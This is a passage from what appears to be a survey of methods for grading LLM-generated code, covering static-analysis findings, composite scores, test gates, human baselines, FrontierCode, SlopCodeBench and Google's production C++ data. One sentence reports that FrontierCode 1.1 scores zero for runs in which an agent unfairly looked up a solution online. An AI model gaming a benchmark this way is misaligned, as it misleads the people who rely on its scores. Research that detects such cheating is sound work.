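Huang and colleagues repeated their analysis on HumanEval with 29 of the 73 models, chosen from those still available. Most of the broad patterns held, but the relation between correctness and code structure changed. The tendency of more correct models to write longer code was weaker than on LiveCodeBench. Their code usually had fewer Pylint findings, especially warnings and errors, fewer SonarQube maintainability findings, and a higher maintainability index.

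HumanEval's problems are easier than LiveCodeBench's and need less code, so a strong model has less reason to write more than a weak one. The change of models could also explain part of the difference, since 44 of the original 73 are missing. Analysing the same 29 models on LiveCodeBench would separate the two explanations. Until then, claims like "better models write more complex code" should name the benchmark.

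### Profiles, weighted sums and joint rates

A grader can report the pass rate and each static measure separately, as a profile. Huang and colleagues do this because the measures have different meanings and scales, so any weighting would be subjective. Siddeeq and colleagues refuse to compute a composite score for much the same reason. A profile shows where models differ, but not which is better overall when one is more correct and the other is cleaner. It also makes it easy to publicise whichever measure favours a particular model.

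A weighted sum turns the profile into one number. *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (2026) combines five quality scores this way and reports the pass rate separately. The maintainability score is based on the maintainability index, and the security score is based on the number of high-risk findings relative to a reference program. The weights can be misleading, because a measure on which all models score about the same barely affects the ranking, however large its weight.

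A joint rate counts a program only if it passes the tests and is clean. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses a joint rate based on tests alone, called Func-Sec@k. It is the pass@k formula with c as the number of samples that pass both the functional and the security tests. The paper also reports the functional and security rates separately, to show whether improving security reduced the amount of working code.

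The same sample has to both work and be secure. Suppose 3 of 10 samples work and a different 3 are secure. For k = 5, the functional and secure rates are each about 0.917. Multiplying them would give 0.84, but the joint rate is 0 because no sample meets both requirements.

Static analysis also requires someone to decide what counts as clean. Requiring zero findings from every rule would exclude nearly everything, since Qwen3-235B's correct programs averaged more than five Pylint findings even on Easy tasks. That requirement is also harder for longer programs to meet. The model's SonarQube maintainability findings averaged 0.63 per program on Easy tasks and 2.38 on Hard ones, at almost the same density. If the findings were scattered at random, about 53% of the Easy programs would have none, compared with 9% of the Hard ones. It is more useful to define clean code as code that breaks none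 of a short list of rules, limited to those the team would reject code for breaking.

### An example with 100 tasks

Suppose models A and B attempt the same 100 tasks. Model A passes 80, and 40 of those programs are clean. Model B passes 70, and 49 of those are clean.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 80% | 70% | A |
| Clean share of passing programs | 50% | 70% | B |
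| Joint rate: passes and is clean | 40% | 49% | B |
| Average of pass rate and clean share of passing programs | 65% | 70% | B |
| Average of pass rate and joint rate | 60% | 59.5% | A |

The last two rows both give half the weight to correctness and half to quality. Their results differ because one measures quality among passing programs and the other among all tasks. To interpret a composite score, readers therefore need to know which programs each part covers, as well as the formula and its weights.

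The rule in the last row can be written with a weight w:

$$\text{score} = w \times \text{pass rate} + (1 - w) \times \text{joint rate}$$

This is the same as giving each clean passing program 1 point, each other passing program w points, and each failing program none. Model A scores 40 + 40w and model B scores 49 + 21w, so they tie when w is 9/19, or about 0.47. Model A is the better choice if a working but untidy program is worth more than 47% of a clean one.

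A team can base w on how long it takes to fix an untidy program compared with writing one from scratch. If fixing takes a third of the time, as METR's reviewers roughly estimated for passing patches, w is about 0.67 and model A leads by 66.7 points to 63. Even a rough estimate is better than choosing 0.5 because it looks neutral.

Model B's nine-point lead on the joint rate is also uncertain. If both models produce clean, correct programs for the same 30 tasks, model A alone does so for another 10, and model B alone for another 19, the bootstrap interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 19 percentage points. Model A could therefore be as good as model B or slightly better. If the proportions stayed the same, the interval would exclude zero with about 135 tasks.

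### Why an empty program must score zero

An empty program has no static analysis findings, so it counts as clean. If a grader averages the pass rate with the share of all programs that are clean, a model that returns only empty files scores 50%, while a model that passes 60 of 100 tasks and writes clean code for 30 scores 45%.

Real models show the same problem in a milder form. *Beyond Correctness* reports correctness and the maintainability index for 28 models. CodeLlama-34B-Python had the lowest correctness, 19.2%, and the highest maintainability index, 85.3. The most correct model, o1-mini, solved 70.1% and had the lowest index, 64.4. In a weighted sum of these two numbers, CodeLlama would score higher than o1-mini whenever correctness had less than about 29% of the weight.

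A test gate prevents this by giving a program no credit for quality unless it passes the tests. The joint rate already includes this gate. For a weighted sum, the grader should set every quality score of a failing program to zero before averaging over all tasks. *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* applies a similar rule to efficiency and resource use, setting each to zero if its test suite fails. The gate matters even more for static scores, because an analyser can process a program that does nothing. CQBench's minimum function length is a much weaker safeguard, since a function can be long enough and still wrong.

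The share of passing programs that are clean is 0/0 for a model that passes nothing, so the grader should set it to zero in that case. Before scoring any model, it is worth testing the grader by submitting two programs for each task, one that is empty and one that always returns the same value. If either scores above zero, the gate or the tests need fixing.

### Choosing human code as a baseline

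Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree on whether model-written code has a higher finding density than code that people write. *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2025) found more smells in model-written Java than in professional code. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues, 2025) found fewer suspected bugs in model-written Python than in human solutions.

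| | Paul and colleagues | Santa Molison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-3.5, Codex, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Falcon-7B | GPT-4o with two kinds of prompt, and a fine-tuned version |
| Tasks | 500 from textbooks and 500 from Stack Overflow | Problems from programming contests and practice sites |
| Human code | Textbook answers and highly rated Stack Overflow answers | Solutions posted on those sites |
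| Analysers | PMD, Checkstyle and DesigniteJava | SonarQube with default rules |
| Main result | 63% more smells per program in model-written code | Far fewer suspected bugs in model-written code |

The human programs had different purposes. Textbook authors write code for other people to read, and Stack Overflow users vote for answers they find helpful. A contest solution only has to pass the judge's tests, and its author may never look at it again. Santa Molison and colleagues note that contestants may have given quality a low priority. So a model could write code of the same quality in both studies and look worse than people in one and better in the other.

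Checkstyle's indentation rule accounts for most of the increase in code smells that Paul and colleagues report. The models averaged 31.65 smells per program and the human solutions 19.38, a difference of 12.27. Indentation findings make up 9.61 of that difference, or 78%, and leaving them out reduces the increase from 63% to 32%. An automatic formatter could remove most indentation findings without changing what the code does.

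The results for the unused-class rule also look like a problem with the set-up. DesigniteJava reported about one unused class per generated program and none in the 1,000 human solutions. A standalone answer often contains a class that nothing else calls, so a difference this complete may come from how the researchers prepared the files. Excluding this rule as well leaves an increase of about 20%. Paul and colleagues also count smells per program without adjusting for length, so longer programs might explain some of that increase.

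Failing programs also distort the ranking of models by smell count. Across all programs, Falcon-7B averaged the fewest smells, at 27.57 per program, but it passed the tests on only 47% of tasks. Its failing programs averaged 23.68 smells, while its correct ones averaged 32.05. Among correct programs alone, Falcon-7B drops from first to third of the four models.

In the Python study, Santa Molison and colleagues give a figure of 87.50% for the most severe bugs in human solutions to introductory problems, and they describe such figures as bug rates. However, the percentages for the human code and the three sets of model-written code add up to 100%, so they are shares of all the suspected bugs at that level. They are consistent with a total of 64 bugs, with 56 in the human code and 5 in the code GPT-4o wrote without examples. Shares also depend on how many programs each group contains, and the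 fine-tuned model's test set had only 480 questions.

In a small check of 15 programs, the human solutions passed every test, while GPT-4o passed 53% without examples. The fine-tuned version had the fewest static analysis findings but passed only 47%. GPT-4o passed 87% with examples, but the examples were human solutions to the same question, so the task was closer to rewriting code than generating it. The comparison needs to be limited to correct programs before anyone can use it to claim that models write more reliable code than people.

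The two studies' findings on smells are closer than their conclusions suggest. On introductory problems, Santa Molison and colleagues found that the odds of a smell were 3.57 times as high in code GPT-4o wrote without being given examples as in human code, which is consistent with the Java result. On interview and competition problems, the differences were not statistically significant. Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026), in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, reviewed 24 studies and likewise found reports of both better and worse quality. The tasks, datasets and measures in those studies varied too much for the results to be combined easily.

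A useful baseline is human code that solves the same tasks and passes the same tests. The grader should run one formatter on both the human and model code before counting findings, and say who wrote the human code and why. For a team deciding whether to use a model, the most relevant baseline is the team's own recently accepted code. Published reference solutions may be unusually tidy. Those that Siddeeq and colleagues wrote had 0.12 style violations per 100 logical lines, and only one of the seven models they tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched that rate.

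### When the prompt asks for quality

The comparisons so far mostly concern default quality, the quality of the code a model writes when the prompt describes only the task. Some benchmarks instead state a quality requirement in the prompt and check whether the model meets it. *Beyond Correctness* introduces one such benchmark, RACE, whose requirements include lines of at most 60 characters, a comment for each function, or a solution split into exactly three functions. For most of these requirements, a program counts as a success if it passes the tests and meets the requirement.

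Checking code against style requirements in the prompt measures how well a model follows instructions. RACE's prompts sometimes require camel-case names such as `maxValue`, although Python programmers normally write `max_value`. Many of the models, including CodeLlama and WizardCoder, complied less than 30% of the time. A model that always uses normal Python names would fail this requirement, even though a reviewer would not object to its default code. Another model might write untidy code by default but score well by following the prompt.

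An experiment with RACE suggests that a model's ability to follow such requests is partly separate from its ability to solve the tasks. Its developers trained a small model on data from the four benchmarks that RACE draws on. After one pass through the data, the model's success rate in adding the requested comments had fallen from 47% to 2.4%. After eight passes, it solved more than 85% of the problems in each benchmark.

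*NoFunEval* (2024) tested 27 code models on stated requirements for efficiency, security and maintainability and found that they generally did poorly. *SWE-IF* (2025) also adds instructions that a program can check, on the grounds that pass@k misses much of what users look for when they accept or reject code. Results from models of that age are weak evidence about current ones, but the distinction between the quality a prompt requests and the quality a model produces by default still applies.

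Siddeeq and colleagues measured test results and static analysis findings on the same tasks. Their second prompt told each model to put security first, for example by checking all inputs. Correctness did not change significantly for any model, and Bandit's findings neither rose nor fell consistently. But all seven models wrote longer and more complex programs. On the common tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's average program grew from 20.5 to 32.3 logical lines, and its cyclomatic complexity rose from 5.45 to 8.08. The extra code may include useful input checks, but the benchmark has no security tests to confirm this.

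A grader should use the prompt that the model's users will use. A team that sends its coding rules with every request needs to know how well the model follows them. People who only describe the task will get the model's default style, and a benchmark whose prompts specify particular qualities may predict that style poorly.

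## Grading changes to an existing codebase and their later cost

Coding agents mostly edit existing projects, which already have static analysis findings, so a grader has to compare the project before and after each edit. Because projects keep changing, researchers can also check whether findings predict how much effort later work takes.

### Comparing findings before and after an edit

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran the same static analysers on the changed files just before and just after each of 302,600 commits (recorded sets of changes to a project) by AI coding assistants. They matched findings that had the same rule and message in both versions and were on the same or a nearby line. They counted an unmatched finding in the later version as introduced if it was on a line the commit had changed, and an unmatched finding in the earlier version as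 fixed.

Even a small edit can upset the matching. Suppose a project contains this file:

```python
import json

def total(rows, skip=[]):
    return sum(r[1] for r in rows if r[0] not in skip)

def export(rows, path):
    try:
        with open(path, "w") as f:
            json.dump(rows, f)
    except Exception:
        print("export failed")
```

The grader uses three Pylint rules, on mutable default values, overly broad exception handlers and unused imports. The file has two findings, the default value on line 3 and the handler on line 10. An agent has to add a function that returns the largest value, and its patch A inserts this above `total`:

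```python
def largest(rows, skip=[]):
    return max(r[1] for r in rows if r[0] not in skip)
```

The new function starts on line 3 and pushes `total` down to line 6. Pylint gives the same message for both default values. A grader that matches findings by line number will pair the new finding on line 3 with the old one, which was also on line 3, then ignore the finding on line 6 because the patch didn't change that line. Patch A will seem to introduce no new findings. To avoid this, the grader can first use the diff, the line-by-line record of the edit, to find each old line's new position. Old line 3 is now line 6, so the finding on line 6 is the old one and the finding on line 3 is new.

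Matching findings by message can also fail. Pylint's message about too many arguments includes the number of arguments, so if a function with six gains a seventh, the old finding appears to have been fixed and a new one introduced. Matching on the rule and the function's name avoids this. If a function has moved to another file, the grader can look for a finding from the same rule with the same surrounding code, which is how Liu and colleagues trace old findings in later versions of a project.

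Two other patches, B and C, give `largest` a harmless default, `skip=()`. Patch B also deletes `export`, while patch C narrows the handler in `export` to `except OSError`.

| Patch | Findings afterwards | Introduced | Repaired | Deleted along with their code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: adds a mutable default | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B: deletes `export` | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C: narrows the handler | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

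Patch B introduces a finding because nothing uses the `json` import any more. But the import is on line 1, which the patch didn't change, so the finding wouldn't count under Liu and colleagues' rule. By that rule, patches B and C get the same result, with one finding fixed and none introduced. Patch B looks like an improvement even though it removes a working feature, and a test will fail only if it calls `export`.

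A grader should count every finding in the later version that has no match in the earlier one as introduced, whichever line it is on. It should report findings that disappeared because their code was deleted separately from those that were repaired. Deleting code is often right, for example when nothing uses it, so someone should read a sample of the deletions. The test gate should run the project's full test suite as well as the tests for the new feature.

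The finding density of the whole project is almost useless for judging one patch. If a 100-line patch adds ten findings to a project with 50,000 lines and 1,000 findings, the project's density goes from 2.00 to 2.02 per 100 lines. The patch's own density is 10 per 100 lines, five times the project's usual rate.

For an edit, the human baseline should also start from the same version of the project. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study with such a baseline. The researchers will restore each project to its state just before a developer fixed an issue, have an agent fix the same issue without access to the project's later history, and run the same analysers on the developer's and the agent's versions. They will use only fixes from before 2021, so that AI tools cannot have helped the developers, but models may have seen fixes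 that old in training.

### FrontierCode's quality rubrics

Matching findings cannot show whether a patch changes more than it needs to or ignores a helper function the project already has. FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, adds checks for such problems to its tests. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the first version, which has 150 tasks. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each one.

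Each task has its own criteria. Some run tests or the project's style checks. Others limit which files the patch may touch and how many lines it may change. An LLM judge grades qualities such as readability and adherence to the project's conventions. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail, because tests that pass there cannot detect the problem the agent had to solve.

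Maintainers mark a criterion as a blocker if failing it would stop them from merging the patch. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight. For example, if the weights add up to 10 and the patch fails only a non-blocking readability criterion with a weight of 2, it scores 80%. Blockers work like a test gate, but they also cover quality problems that the maintainers consider serious enough to prevent a merge.

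One task asks for a `LOG_WARNING()` function that prints warnings to the error stream, and for the project to use it everywhere. Claude Opus 4.8 regularly used it for the first line of a long warning and then wrote the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The output is the same, but if someone later makes `LOG_WARNING()` write to a file, only the first line will go there. The maintainers made using the function correctly a blocking requirement.

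FrontierCode's pass rate is stricter than an ordinary test result because some of its blockers concern quality. Kadam found a small gap between the share of correct patches and the full score. If "correct" there means clearing every blocker, the gap leaves out the worst quality problems and understates how much quality matters.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the current version, which has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. This version also puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the request didn't mention. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on version 1.1. SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth of the eight models that Cognition compares, and its score fell from 50.0% to 23.9%. A model's rank therefore depends on what the maintainers choose to require, just as it depends on the rules chosen for an analyser.

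Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the criteria. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 also gives zero to runs in which the agent unfairly looked up a solution online.

*SWE Atlas* (2026), a separate benchmark, suggests that the gap between functional checks and rubrics also exists outside Cognition's tasks. In one of its tasks, the agent writes tests for existing code, and the functional check is whether those tests catch faults planted in that code. Even the strongest of eight models passed this check more often than it met the rubric's essential criteria.

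### Agents that extend their own code

A single patch cannot show whether an agent's design will make the next change harder. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this by having agents extend their own programs. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new requirement and its own code from the previous one, but no record of the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests.

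In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add support for JavaScript and C++, then patterns based on code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that writes its first version for Python alone will have to rework it repeatedly.

Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. Each function f has a mass, which depends on its cyclomatic complexity CC and its source lines of code:

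$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines}(f)}$$

$$\text{erosion} = \frac{\text{total mass of functions with CC} > 10}{\text{total mass of all functions}}$$

Suppose a program has three functions with complexity 3 and 16 lines each, and a fourth with complexity 10 and 36 lines. The masses are 12, 12, 12 and 60. No function exceeds the threshold, so erosion is 0. If the agent adds one condition to the fourth function without adding a line, its complexity becomes 11, its mass becomes 66, and erosion rises to 66/102, or about 0.65. One extra branch can therefore change erosion a lot in a small program. An agent could also bring erosion back to 0 by splitting the function in two, whether or not the split makes sense.

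Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or break one of 137 rules against wasteful patterns, such as a variable used only once. A line that does both counts once.

Erosion rose between the first and last checkpoint in 77% of the agents' trajectories, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to a program's `main` function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 and from a complexity of 13 to 92.

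Measuring only rule violations would have missed most of this decline, because their density rose by just 0.3% while duplication rose by 96%. A grader who follows a project through many edits should therefore also track duplication and the most complex functions.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues computed the same measures for 473 open-source Python projects, sampling up to 30 commits from the history of each.

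| | Agents' programs | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |

The agents' code was much more verbose than the human code, and only 18 of the 473 human projects exceeded the agents' average. Verbosity rose in nearly as many human projects as agent trajectories, so some growth in duplication is normal. The rates per step are harder to compare because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small program, while some of the human projects have up to two million lines, where even a badly written feature would hardly change the average.

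Most of the agents' programs also failed some tests. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of checkpoints, partly because tests from earlier checkpoints still apply, so one early mistake can cause failures at every later checkpoint. Orlanski and colleagues computed erosion and verbosity without regard to the test results. Comparing only the programs that passed every test would leave few programs, but it would show whether the decline also affects code that a project might accept.

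They also tried a prompt that told agents to avoid huge functions, heavy nesting, single-use variables and similar faults. GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But the prompt names many of the faults the two measures count, so neither measure is held out. GPT-5.5 passed every test at 9.2% of checkpoints, down from 14.8%, and the average cost per checkpoint rose from $1.51 to $1.68. If less eroded code were much cheaper to extend, the cost should have fallen, though the extra care the prompt asks for also costs money.

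### How long findings last

Static analysis may overstate a commit's effect if developers soon fix what it finds. To check this, Liu and colleagues looked for each introduced finding in the latest version of its project. The commits they studied introduced 484,366 findings, 89.3% of which were code smells, and 22.7% of the findings they traced remained in the latest version.

That figure is easy to misread in either direction. A finding can disappear because someone fixed it, but also because someone deleted the whole function or rewrote the line next to it, which breaks the match. Liu and colleagues also scanned side branches, and findings on a branch that was never merged would count as gone. On the other hand, recent findings have had little time to disappear. The share that survives a fixed period, such as 90 days, would be easier to interpret.

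The findings also came from a minority of commits, between 7.5% and 14.8% depending on the assistant. If those shares apply to all 302,600 commits, each commit with findings introduced between 11 and 21 on average. A team might gain more by stopping the few worst commits than by lowering the average.

The 22.7% should be compared with a figure for human-written code, since people leave findings in place too. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a design that can supply one. It compares each AI-generated file with two human-written files from the same project, in the same language and of similar size where possible, and tracks later edits and reversals over 7, 30 and 90 days. These changes measure later cost only indirectly, because developers also edit useful files more often.

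### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studies whole projects before and after their developers adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool. It uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in these projects with the change in similar projects that did not adopt Cursor. If warnings rose by 40% in the adopting projects and 10% in the others, the estimated effect of Cursor would be roughly 30 percentage points. This estimate assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without Cursor. That would be wrong if, for example, teams tend to adopt Cursor just as they start a burst of new work.

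Kadam reports that development sped up greatly but only briefly, while static analysis warnings and code complexity rose and stayed higher. *The Hidden Cost of Vibe Coding*, a blog post by TestCollab, which sells testing software, reports that lines added rose by 281% in the first month, but the gain faded after two months. Warnings rose by 30.3% and complexity by 41.6%. The share of duplicated lines did not change significantly, unlike in SlopCodeBench.

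Some of the lasting increase may come from the projects' growth. The adopting projects added 28.6% more lines on average, and a larger codebase has more warnings and more branches even if its code is no worse. The figures also don't identify which code the AI wrote, because the study identifies adoption from signs such as Cursor's configuration files, as Liu and colleagues point out.

He et al. also estimate that the extra warnings and complexity slowed later development. This is the most direct evidence from real projects that such measures predict later slowdowns. The estimate is statistical, not experimental, so a large backlog of rushed features could have caused both the warnings and the slowdown.

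### Production C++ at Google

Google can observe more of this chain because its tools record who or what writes each piece of code. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) covers 3.52 million code changes from April 2025 to April 2026, a period when the AI-generated share of submitted code rose from 29% to 69%. Its detailed analysis covers 10.46 million lines of C++.

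The tools record authorship for each changed byte as the developer works, so nobody has to guess it afterwards. If an AI tool wrote 30 of the 40 bytes on a line, a finding on that line counts as 0.75 of an AI finding and 0.25 of a human one. The study can therefore include code that people and AI tools wrote together.

The AI-generated code had 1.23 times the human rate of efficiency findings and 1.08 times the rate of maintainability findings, but slightly fewer correctness findings, at 0.94 times the human rate. Two categories made up 82% of the excess. One, with a ratio of 1.39, covers needless copying and memory allocation. Tran and colleagues call the other, with a ratio of 1.15, "interface and coupling burden". Nearly 99% of its findings come from rules about which header files the code includes and what it defines in them, rather than from the bad design its name suggests. Such problems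 can slow down builds but are usually easy to fix.

AI-generated changes took more effort to review than human changes. They received 1.39 times as many comments and 1.92 times as many comment threads that the author had to resolve before submitting, and they took 1.19 times as long to merge. These ratios are not adjusted for size. The median AI-generated change had 89 changed lines, compared with 33 for a human one, so size alone could explain much of the extra effort. Tran and colleagues also do not break down the review results by category of finding, so the study cannot show that any kind of finding causes more review work.

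The AI-generated code had fewer correctness findings than the human code, but its builds failed about 1.3 times as often. Sanitizers, tools that detect memory errors and similar faults while a program runs, also reported problems at about 1.3 times the human rate. Size may again explain some of the difference, since larger changes have more chances to fail. Once merged, AI-generated changes were reverted at about 0.9 times the human rate.

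The study links particular findings only to computing cost. Tran and colleagues compared mostly AI-generated functions with mostly human-written ones that had seen similar amounts of editing. By early 2026, processor use had grown to 1.31 times its starting level for the AI-heavy functions and 1.25 times for the human ones. Memory use had grown to 1.36 and 1.25 times, respectively. The "5–8% increase" in the study's summary is this difference in growth, so it does not mean that an AI-generated function uses 5–8% more computing power than a human one.

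The table lists features of the code alongside changes in where the functions spent their processor time. The last column gives the change for AI-heavy functions minus the change for human ones, in percentage points.

| Feature of the code | AI rate relative to human rate | Where processor time went | Difference in shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit loops | about 2.0 | Direct execution | +3.46 |
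| Standard-library calls | about 0.4 | Shared libraries | −1.08 |
| Warnings about needless copying | 1.39 | Creating objects | +1.36 |
| Warnings about adding items to containers | about 2.0 | Vectors, a kind of list | +0.10 |
| Warnings about looking up items in maps | about 2.0 | Map lookups | +0.07 |

How much more often a warning appeared in AI-generated code was a poor guide to the associated difference in processor time. Warnings about containers and maps were twice as common in AI-generated code but were associated with tiny differences, while the smaller excess of copying warnings was associated with a much larger one. The largest difference was associated with explicit loops, which are a structural feature of the code rather than a warning. These are only loose associations, because Tran and colleagues compared two groups of functions. They did not show that a function with a copying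 warning uses more processor time than a similar function without one.

Careful review did not remove the inefficient code. Tran and colleagues found no clear relation between whether the code remained and how long the review lasted or how many rounds it took, though they had expected it to remain more often when reviewers were tired or too trusting.

They also tested whether feedback could reduce these findings. A coding agent rewrote 50 functions with three versions of a prompt, three times each. With the basic prompt, the functions averaged 1.26 targeted findings each. When the prompt named the kinds of inefficiency to avoid, the average fell 11.1% to 1.12, or about seven fewer findings across the 50 functions.

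A held-out measure, based on processor instructions and memory use, also improved. A function scores 1 if it is more efficient than the original, 0.5 if about equal and 0 if worse. The average rose from 0.294 to 0.385, and general feedback that named no categories produced about half of that gain. Since the average stayed below 0.5, even the best prompt made functions less efficient more often than it improved them.

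### Whether smells predict effort and faults

Older studies of human developers give better evidence on maintenance effort because they recorded it directly. Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, hired six developers to change four Java systems that all did the same job. A plug-in in the developers' code editor recorded how long they spent on each file. After adjustment for file size and the number of changes, none of the 12 code smells was associated with significantly more effort, and one was associated with less. File size and the number of changes accounted for almost all of the variation in effort that the analysis could explain.

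This is strong evidence against using a count of smells to estimate effort, but it does not show that smells are harmless. Smelly code may need more changes, and adjusting for the number of changes would hide that part of the effect. The study also had only six developers. And a smell that takes an expert just a minute longer to understand could still cause mistakes.

In *Are SonarQube Rules Inducing Bugs?*, Lenarduzzi and colleagues (2020) traced faults in 21 mature open-source Java projects back to the commits that caused them and checked which SonarQube findings those commits contained. Only 25 of the 202 rules had any link to faults, and those links were weak. The rules that SonarQube labels as bugs generally did not indicate where the faults were. A grader should therefore check the individual rules before using SonarQube's bug count to predict failures.

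Orlanski and colleagues used SlopCodeBench to run a similar check for agents, correlating several measures of the code at one checkpoint with the cost and test results of the next checkpoint.

| Measure of the current code | Correlation with the next checkpoint's cost | Correlation with its pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 0.50 | −0.21 |
| Highest cyclomatic complexity | 0.36 | −0.12 |
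| Average cyclomatic complexity | 0.22 | −0.05 |
| Erosion | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Rule violations per line | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Share of duplicated code | 0.11 | −0.04 |

The number of lines of code predicts both outcomes better than any of the quality measures. Taken at face value, lines of code account for about 25% of the variation in cost, while erosion accounts for about 3%. Part of the relation with length may arise because later checkpoints have both more code and harder requirements. Still, these results agree with those for human developers. When an agent solves a task with twice as much code as necessary, the extra length is a reason to expect higher costs, even if the analyser finds nothing wrong with the code.

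*MaintainCoder* (2025), by Wang, Ling and colleagues, measures maintainability more directly by changing the requirements after a model has written its code. It then checks whether the code can be adapted to pass the new tests and how much of it must change. Unlike SlopCodeBench, it does not carry an agent's code through a series of changes, so it cannot show problems building up. But a grader can use it to test different programs against the same change.

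A team can run such a test on its own tasks by taking correct programs from two models, asking the same agent to make the same change to each, and recording how often the changed programs pass and what each change costs. The team could then see which findings and scores predicted those outcomes, and drop the ones that predicted nothing. If each model edited its own code instead, a model that writes poor code but edits it well could appear to write code that is easy to maintain. The results would apply only to maintenance by the chosen agent, since people might find different code hard to change.

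## Checking the scores against human judgement

It can take months to find out how much work a piece of code causes, but a developer can rate a short function in a few minutes. Researchers therefore often check quality scores against ratings. Malviya-Thakur and colleagues distinguish between constructs, metrics and indicators. Maintainability is a construct, a property that nobody can observe directly. A count of findings is a metric, a repeatable calculation, and it becomes an indicator when someone uses it to infer maintainability. Nobody can tell from the count alone whether that inference is justified. Ratings are indicators too, because someone who reads 20 lines for the first time can only guess what maintaining them would be like.

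### Ratings of human-written code

Cognitive complexity, which SonarSource introduced in 2017, is the best supported of the structural scores. In *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability* (2020), university researchers Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner gathered about 24,000 evaluations of 427 code snippets from earlier experiments, correlated each set with the score and pooled the correlations. As Kadam summarises it, people took longer to understand snippets with higher scores and rated them as harder to understand. Results were mixed on whether they understood those snippets less correctly.

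A grader can therefore defend a cognitive complexity limit for flagging code that is slow to read. There is weaker evidence that the limit flags code people will misread, which is what causes mistakes. Longer snippets take longer to read and usually have more branches, so length may explain part of the link between complexity and reading time.

Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner (2020) produced the best-known set of ratings for whole Java classes. They had 70 professionals assess code from nine projects, and combined the assessments into a consensus label for each of more than 500 classes. Of the aspects they asked about, understandability mattered most to the overall judgement. The professionals disagreed significantly in 17% of cases, so even experienced raters don't always provide a single right answer to check a metric against.

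Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill (2024) used these labels in *Ghost Echoes Revealed* to compare several automated measures, including the maintainability index, SonarQube's maintainability rating and Code Health, a score that the company CodeScene bases on code smells. Code Health matched the best machine-learning model and was more accurate than the average expert. Borg and colleagues warned that SonarQube produced many false positives, and they questioned earlier studies that had treated its output as ground truth.

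Borg and Tornhill work for CodeScene, which sells Code Health and competes with SonarQube. They did not collect the ratings, which limits how far they could have shaped the test, but someone without a stake should repeat the comparison. Being more accurate than the average expert is also less impressive than it sounds, because the correct answer is defined as the experts' consensus. Consensus evens out individual quirks, so a consistent measure can come closer to it than any one person does.

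Checking individual smells against human judgement means asking whether developers agree that a flagged class or method has the problem. In *Beyond Strict Rules*, Souza, Santana and colleagues (2026) asked 76 developers to inspect 268 candidates for nine smells. The code came from 30 popular open-source Java projects, not from language models. The researchers took one candidate for each smell from each project so that no project or smell dominated, then removed two duplicates.

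The researchers then compared the developers' verdicts with those of four language models and of conventional smell detectors. The language models did well on large classes and long methods, which are defined mostly by size. They had mixed results on "feature envy", where a method uses another class's data more than its own, and "refused bequest", where a subclass ignores most of what it inherits. Combining the votes of four models and two analysers gave the best balance of precision and recall for five of the nine smells, but it also produced more false alarms on the complicated ones.

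With about 30 candidates per smell, small differences between detectors are weak evidence that one is better. If 15 of the candidates are real and a detector finds 12 of them, its recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 96%. The broad difference between smells of size and smells of design is more believable, because Souza and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which analysers' results poorly matched developers' judgements of what counts as a smell.

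### Readability scores for generated code

A score that works on human-written code may not work on a model's code. Language models usually produce consistent spacing and conventional names, so the cues that separate tidy from untidy human code may hardly vary in their output.

In *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach*, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2024) had 390 programmers rate the readability of 120 AI-generated Java snippets. The ratings had a limited correlation with the scores from existing readability models, which other researchers had trained on ratings of human-written code.

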